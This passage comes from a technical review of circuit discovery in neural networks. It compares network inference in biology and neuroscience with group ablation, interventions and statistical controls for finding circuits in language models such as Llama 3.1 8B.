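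Marbach and colleagues then tested 53 new links that the averaged *E. coli* network predicted and confirmed 23. The success rate depended heavily on the transcription factor. They confirmed 10 of 12 predictions for purR, which regulates a basic process that varied across many of the experiments, but none for rhaR, which controls the breakdown of a sugar that no experiment had tested. Similarly, a set of texts that rarely activates a circuit will contain little information about its edges.

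### Which parts of a protein touch

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two positions touch in the folded shape, a harmful change at one often leads to the evolution of a compensating change at the other, so touching positions are correlated across species. Positions that do not touch can also be correlated indirectly, through a chain of touching positions that links them.

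In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue coevolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues removed the indirect correlations by fitting a pairwise model. This model resembles the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE features, but each position has 21 possible states (20 amino acids and a gap) instead of two. They approximated the couplings quickly by inverting a covariance matrix. They tested the method on 131 protein families with known structures, ignoring pairs close together along the chain and counting two positions as touching if they were within 0.8 nanometres.

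On average, 84% of the 20 strongest pairs in a protein family were real contacts. In half of the structures, the method could identify at least 52 pairs while staying 70% accurate. The corresponding number for mutual information, which does not remove indirect correlations, was 5.

PSICOV is even closer to the methods in the earlier sections. *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* describes it as a sparse maximum-likelihood estimate of the inverse covariance matrix, which is what the graphical lasso computes. In a test on 150 proteins, PSICOV reported one long-range pair for every five positions in the chain. At least half of these pairs were correct for 118 of the proteins.

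Several things made this problem easier than finding a circuit:

- **There were many roughly independent samples.** Related species have nearly identical proteins, so Morcos and colleagues gave less weight to sequences that were more than 80% identical to others. That left each family with more than 1,000 effective sequences. In the two families where they tested smaller samples, about 250 were enough to get the top pairs almost entirely right. The median protein in PSICOV's test set had over 600, according to *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning*.
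- **Few pairs touch.** One domain with 274 positions has about 2,300 contacts, or 6% of the possible pairs.
- **A few strong pairs are useful.** If 17 of the top 20 pairs in that domain were correct, they would be less than 1% of its contacts. Researchers can combine such a list with what they know about how proteins fold, so they don't need the complete graph that recovery theorems guarantee.
- **Contacts have no direction.** An undirected graph of direct dependencies is therefore the right kind of answer.

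Many of the errors also had identifiable causes. Some pairs that were far apart within one copy of a protein touched when several copies joined together. In one enzyme, two distant positions both hold the same manganese ion, which acts as a hidden variable because it is not in the sequences. In another family, all top 20 pairs were contacts in one protein's structure, but only 13 were contacts in another's, because part of the protein had moved. A regression over many texts can mix different circuits in the same way.

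### How a language model compares

In some ways, a language model is a much better subject than a brain or a cell. Researchers can record every activation exactly, whereas the brain studies often had only a fraction of the neurons or a blurred signal, and the yeast studies measured mRNA rather than the proteins that mattered. Researchers lose some of this advantage when they replace the activations with SAE features, which are imperfect estimates. They can also run a model on as many texts as they like. However, in Das and Fiete's simulations, inference still produced false connections despite complete recordings and plenty of data.

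The known order of the layers is a clearer advantage. It gives every edge a direction, which partial correlation could not do in the connectomics challenge, and it removes the false edges between co-parents. Researchers still have to work out which of the many earlier components matter, and feed-forward loops remain difficult.

The most serious disadvantage of artificial networks is probably that they lack independent noise. Neurons and cells each have many sources of variation that others don't share, and in Allier and colleagues' simulations, more of this variation made the weights easier to recover. Features that occur together in language will be strongly correlated, and with strong correlations, a small mismatch between the regression and the real computation creates large false edges.

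GPT-2 small is also far more densely wired than these benchmark networks. Genes in the simulated DREAM5 network have an average of 2.4 regulators each, and a neuron in the connectomics challenge has about 15 inputs. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs, although far fewer may matter for a single task.

Finally, finding only some of the edges is less useful for a circuit than for a protein. The quote-closing circuit has only 9 edges, and missing one could hide how information reaches the output. If a method had an independent 90% chance of finding each edge, it would find all 9 edges 39% of the time.

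## What do interventions add, and how many are needed?

A language model has no noise of its own, but researchers can add some by changing activations while the model runs. An intervention sets a component to a value the researcher chooses, regardless of the text, so the component no longer depends on its inputs. Two variables that always change together in recordings can then vary separately.

Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output Y copies only A. In recorded data, A, B and Y are always equal, so every correlation is 1. Weights of 1 for A and 0 for B fit perfectly, but so does any other pair that sums to 1, and recording more texts will not help. Interventions show which unit Y depends on, because changing A alone changes Y and changing B alone does not.

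Random noise works as well as fixed values. If X has variance 1 and the researcher adds independent noise of variance v to A and to B, the covariance matrix of A and B has 1 + v on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. That matrix is invertible for any v above 0, so regressing Y on the two recorded activations gives the true weights, 1 and 0.

The same approach extends to a whole linear network. If every recorded unit receives its own noise, regressing each unit on the units in earlier layers recovers all the direct edges from a single data set. If the order is unknown, more experiments are needed, where an experiment means a whole data set, not a single run. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. For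 10,000 variables that is 15 experiments, compared with a bound of 9,999 when each experiment randomises only one variable. The theorem assumes no hidden variables or feedback.

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) presents a practical algorithm that uses one set of interventions per variable. The algorithm provably converges to the correct graph if the data include every common cause, and it does not strictly require faithfulness. In simulations, it averaged less than one error per graph on graphs with 1,000 variables.

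These results concern the complete graph of direct influences, which is dense in an ordinary transformer. To find a circuit, researchers need to identify only the few components that matter for one behaviour, which is a compressed-sensing problem.

### Testing components in groups

The direct way to find those components is to ablate every component in the model one at a time, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how much the model's performance changes. With 10,000 components this takes 10,000 runs, and most of the ablations barely change performance.

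Ablating random groups is more efficient. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 components matter and each run ablates a random 100. About 82% of runs will include none of the 20, and each of those runs clears 100 components at once. The researcher then fits

y = β₀ + Φx + noise

where y lists the measured performance in each run and β₀ is the performance of the intact model. Φ has a row for each run and a column for each component, with a 1 wherever the run ablated that component. The unknown x contains the effect of ablating each component, and the lasso can estimate it.

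In this application, unlike the earlier ones to neural networks, the experimenter chooses the measurement matrix, which is how compressed sensing is meant to be used. The matrix also has no recording error, because the experimenter knows exactly which components each run ablated. For s = 20 components out of p = 10,000, s log(p/s) is about 124, and Wainwright's threshold for the lasso, which applies to Gaussian matrices, is about 390. A few hundred runs might therefore replace 10,000.

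The method assumes that few components have sizeable effects and that the effect of ablating a group is close to the sum of its members' separate effects.

### Group stimulation of neurons

Neuroscientists face the same problem when mapping which neurons connect to a given neuron. They can stimulate candidates one at a time with light, but *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* points out that most of these stimulations produce no response, because connections are sparse. *Compressive sensing of functional connectivity maps from patterned optogenetic stimulation* (Navarro and Oweiss, 2023) uses simulations to study stimulating random groups of neurons instead.

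Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, tested the idea on slices of cortex. They stimulated ten neurons at a time while recording the current in one other neuron. Across 14 experiments with 2,619 candidates, they compared the connections found this way with those found by stimulating the same neurons one at a time. On average, 95% of the connections from group stimulation also appeared in the single-neuron results, and it found 84% of the single-neuron connections. Group stimulation needed less than 0.2 seconds of stimulation per candidate, compared with 0.8 seconds for single neurons analysed with the same algorithm.

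A standard compressed-sensing algorithm did much worse. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, it never reached the target accuracy, however long the experiment ran. This is mainly because light does not always make a neuron fire, so the experimenter does not know exactly which neurons were active in each trial. Triplett and colleagues therefore had to estimate the firing along with the connections. Ablation in a language model avoids this problem because it always takes effect, so the experimenter knows which components were ablated.

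Triplett and colleagues also checked whether effects add up, since stimulated neurons might inhibit one another and make the response to a group smaller than the sum of the individual responses. For each group, they fitted the model without that group's data and then predicted its response. The predictions explained 71% of the variance on average, with no systematic sign of such interactions.

### Random ablation in language models

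Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied group ablation to the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. In each run they set between 1% and 5% of the heads to zero and measured the model's score on a task, ablating every head about equally often across runs. They then fitted a lasso to the results and selected the five heads whose ablation they estimated would lower the score most.

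The table shows how many percentage points the score fell when the five heads chosen by each method were ablated. The repeated search tests every head again after each choice, which takes 5,120 evaluations. The single pass takes 1,024, and the group method took 100 or 200.

| Task | Repeated search | Single pass | Random groups | Random groups, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
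| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The group method clearly finds heads that matter. Ablating five random heads lowered the maths score by only 6 points, and ablating the chosen maths heads lowered the average score on general benchmarks by about 1 point. But the results Bair and colleagues compare with the exhaustive searches are better than the method's averages over seeds, especially for rhyming.

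The saving is also smaller once tuning is included. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of runs (100, 200 and 300) with three ablation rates and keeping the best combination. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method would save much more in a model with many more components, or if the same settings worked across tasks.

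Agreement on individual heads was low. With 300 evaluations, the group method found on average 53% of the top five maths heads from the single pass. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads have large effects and that the ranking of the rest is mostly noise. Ablating just those two lowers the score by about 35 points. Earlier work had independently found that these two heads attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic problem.

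The important heads are not a complete circuit. When Bair and colleagues kept them and ablated most of the others, the model did poorly. The method also does not identify edges, because ablating a head changes everything downstream of it. If *a* influences *c* only through *b*, ablating *a* still changes *c*. One could look for edges by recording later components during the same runs and regressing their activations on those of earlier components, which ablation has made less correlated with one another.

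*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes far more runs, ablating a random 75% of a model's heads 10,000 times for each sample. It then fits a regression with a lasso-type penalty and tests the predictions on held-out ablations.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) relaxes the additivity assumption by including interactions between heads. It used 5,000 random ablations of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. According to Bair and colleagues, it predicts the effects of ablations more accurately than a lasso without interactions. In their own comparison, however, the simpler method used 300 evaluations to choose heads whose ablation did about as much damage as those *ProxySPEX* chose with 500. *ProxySPEX* had a tenth of its original number of runs in that test, but it searched only three layers, which contain both of the important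 maths heads.

In principle, detecting interactions need not take many more runs. If 20 effects and interactions matter in total, allowing for every pair among 10,000 components raises s log(p/s) only from 124 to about 295. In practice, though, a run can reveal an interaction only if it ablates both components. If each run ablates 2% of components, only about one run in 2,500 ablates both members of a given pair.

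### How much to disturb the network

Ablating more components per run gives more information about each one but moves the model further from its normal behaviour. Bair and colleagues warn that ablating too many heads damages the model so much that the important heads no longer stand out.

Llama 3.1 8B scores 78.5% on the maths problems when intact, and ablating either of two heads in layer 1 lowers that by about 77 points. An additive model therefore predicts that ablating both would remove about 154 points, which is impossible. A run that ablates either head also provides almost no information about the other heads, because accuracy is already near zero. This problem affects only 4% of runs when each run ablates 2% of heads, but 75% when each ablates half.

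Small disturbances have a drawback too, because they require more samples. In the example with A and B, suppose Y also has unexplained variation of variance 1. To estimate the weight of A with a standard error of 0.1, the researcher needs about 67 samples if the added noise has variance 1, but about 5,000 if it has variance 0.01. Collecting 5,000 samples from a language model takes little compute, so gentle noise is often better for separating correlated units.

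Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, found the same trade-off in simulated networks of 12 neurons with a built-in rhythm. The method estimated connections from covariances between successive time steps. With at least two-thirds of the neurons recorded and none stimulated, the error was above 4, far worse than the chance level of about 0.54. The rhythm alone varied the activity in too few directions, so the covariance matrix was nearly singular. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03, and strong stimulation increased it again.

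Ablating a head by setting it to its average output usually moves the model less far from normal than setting it to zero. For the maths heads, the two methods had similar effects, with an average drop of 36.3 points using the average output and 40.6 using zero.

### Two pathways that each suffice

Interventions can still leave the circuit ambiguous when a network has backup units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the smallest case. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Recordings of this network are identical to those of the earlier one, in which Y depends only on A.

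Ablating one unit at a time is misleading here. If A is set to 0, B still produces the right output, and vice versa, so neither unit appears to matter.

The usual faithfulness test for circuits instead ablates everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. ("Faithfulness" here has a different meaning than in the faithfulness assumption about independences.) Three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest does not single out one circuit, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule for choosing between them would have to treat them differently.

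More interventions resolve the ambiguity. The researcher sets the value of A or B in the full network and compares the output with each proposed circuit's prediction. Changing a unit outside a circuit does not affect that circuit's prediction. The table shows how often each circuit is wrong if X equals 1 in half of the cases.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
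|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A alone | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B alone | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the circuit with both units is always right. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 gives A the value it would have on a different input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network, a backup may become active only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right set of interventions as an open problem.

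Group ablation detects backups only if it ablates enough of the network. When X is 1, ablating A changes Y only in runs that also ablate B. If each unit is ablated independently with probability q, the regression therefore estimates A's effect as q. That effect is 0.75 at the vision-language study's 75% rate but only 0.02 at the 2% rate, where a lasso would probably set it to zero. Low rates work well for finding components that the intact model needs, but they miss components that have a backup.

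### Many valid circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this ambiguity is in small networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then tested every subnetwork by running it on its own.

A search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations.

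They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Interchange interventions therefore do not guarantee a unique explanation, although they resolved the A-or-B example.

The ambiguity increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

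These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts as a separate circuit, just as "both units" and "A alone" did in the A-or-B example. Most of the networks also learned only one tiny task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so their circuits may be less ambiguous than these experiments suggest, but no one can search them exhaustively to find out.

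Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour, just as physicists use different formulations of mechanics that make identical predictions. They doubt that sparsity is enough to choose between explanations, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a quite different explanation.

The ambiguity matters at least for control. If a researcher found only A in the A-or-B network and removed it to stop a behaviour, the behaviour would not change. The researcher should report that either pathway is sufficient, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

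### Controls on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should run a similar check by applying their whole analysis to networks with random weights.

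The test is simple. Compute a score for the trained network, such as a circuit's accuracy, then repeat the analysis on *K* randomised networks. The p-value is

(1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Cheaper versions randomise only part of the network or rotate its activations.

The paper demonstrates this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the input words, and even random layers passed it on.

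Graphs estimated from activations also need a random network as a control, because features for topics that often occur together in text will be correlated there too. This control is not ideal for edges, since a random network's weights carry real influences from layer to layer and an edge found there may be correct. Comparing the trained network with a random one shows whether an edge depends on what the model learned, but only an intervention can show whether the edge is a real influence.

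### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims about neural networks should list the assumptions under which the evidence supports those claims. For activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, they name three:

- The chosen components include every relevant pathway.
- Patching does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
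- The measured score reflects the behaviour of interest.

They want papers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, how the evidence identifies the cause. The main text should number the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, although six papers partly discussed them. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal such a section. They also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

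They respond to three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and they reply that authors can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. The second is that formal rules are premature, and they reply that they do not impose any particular causal theory. The third is that the section could become boilerplate. They accept this and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

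Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another *Position* paper, make the related argument that claims should match the evidence for them. Recorded activations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about their effects on the tested prompts. Ablating a circuit therefore shows that it affects the behaviour, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. They also say that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a language model, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed.

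The list of assumptions for group ablation would be short. Bair and colleagues already state that few heads matter and that their effects nearly add up. They defend additivity by pointing to the heads the method finds, but predicting the results of held-out ablations would test it more directly. The missing assumption is that no backup can take over from an ablated component. A researcher could check this by repeating the experiment at a higher ablation rate and looking for components whose effects appear only at that rate.
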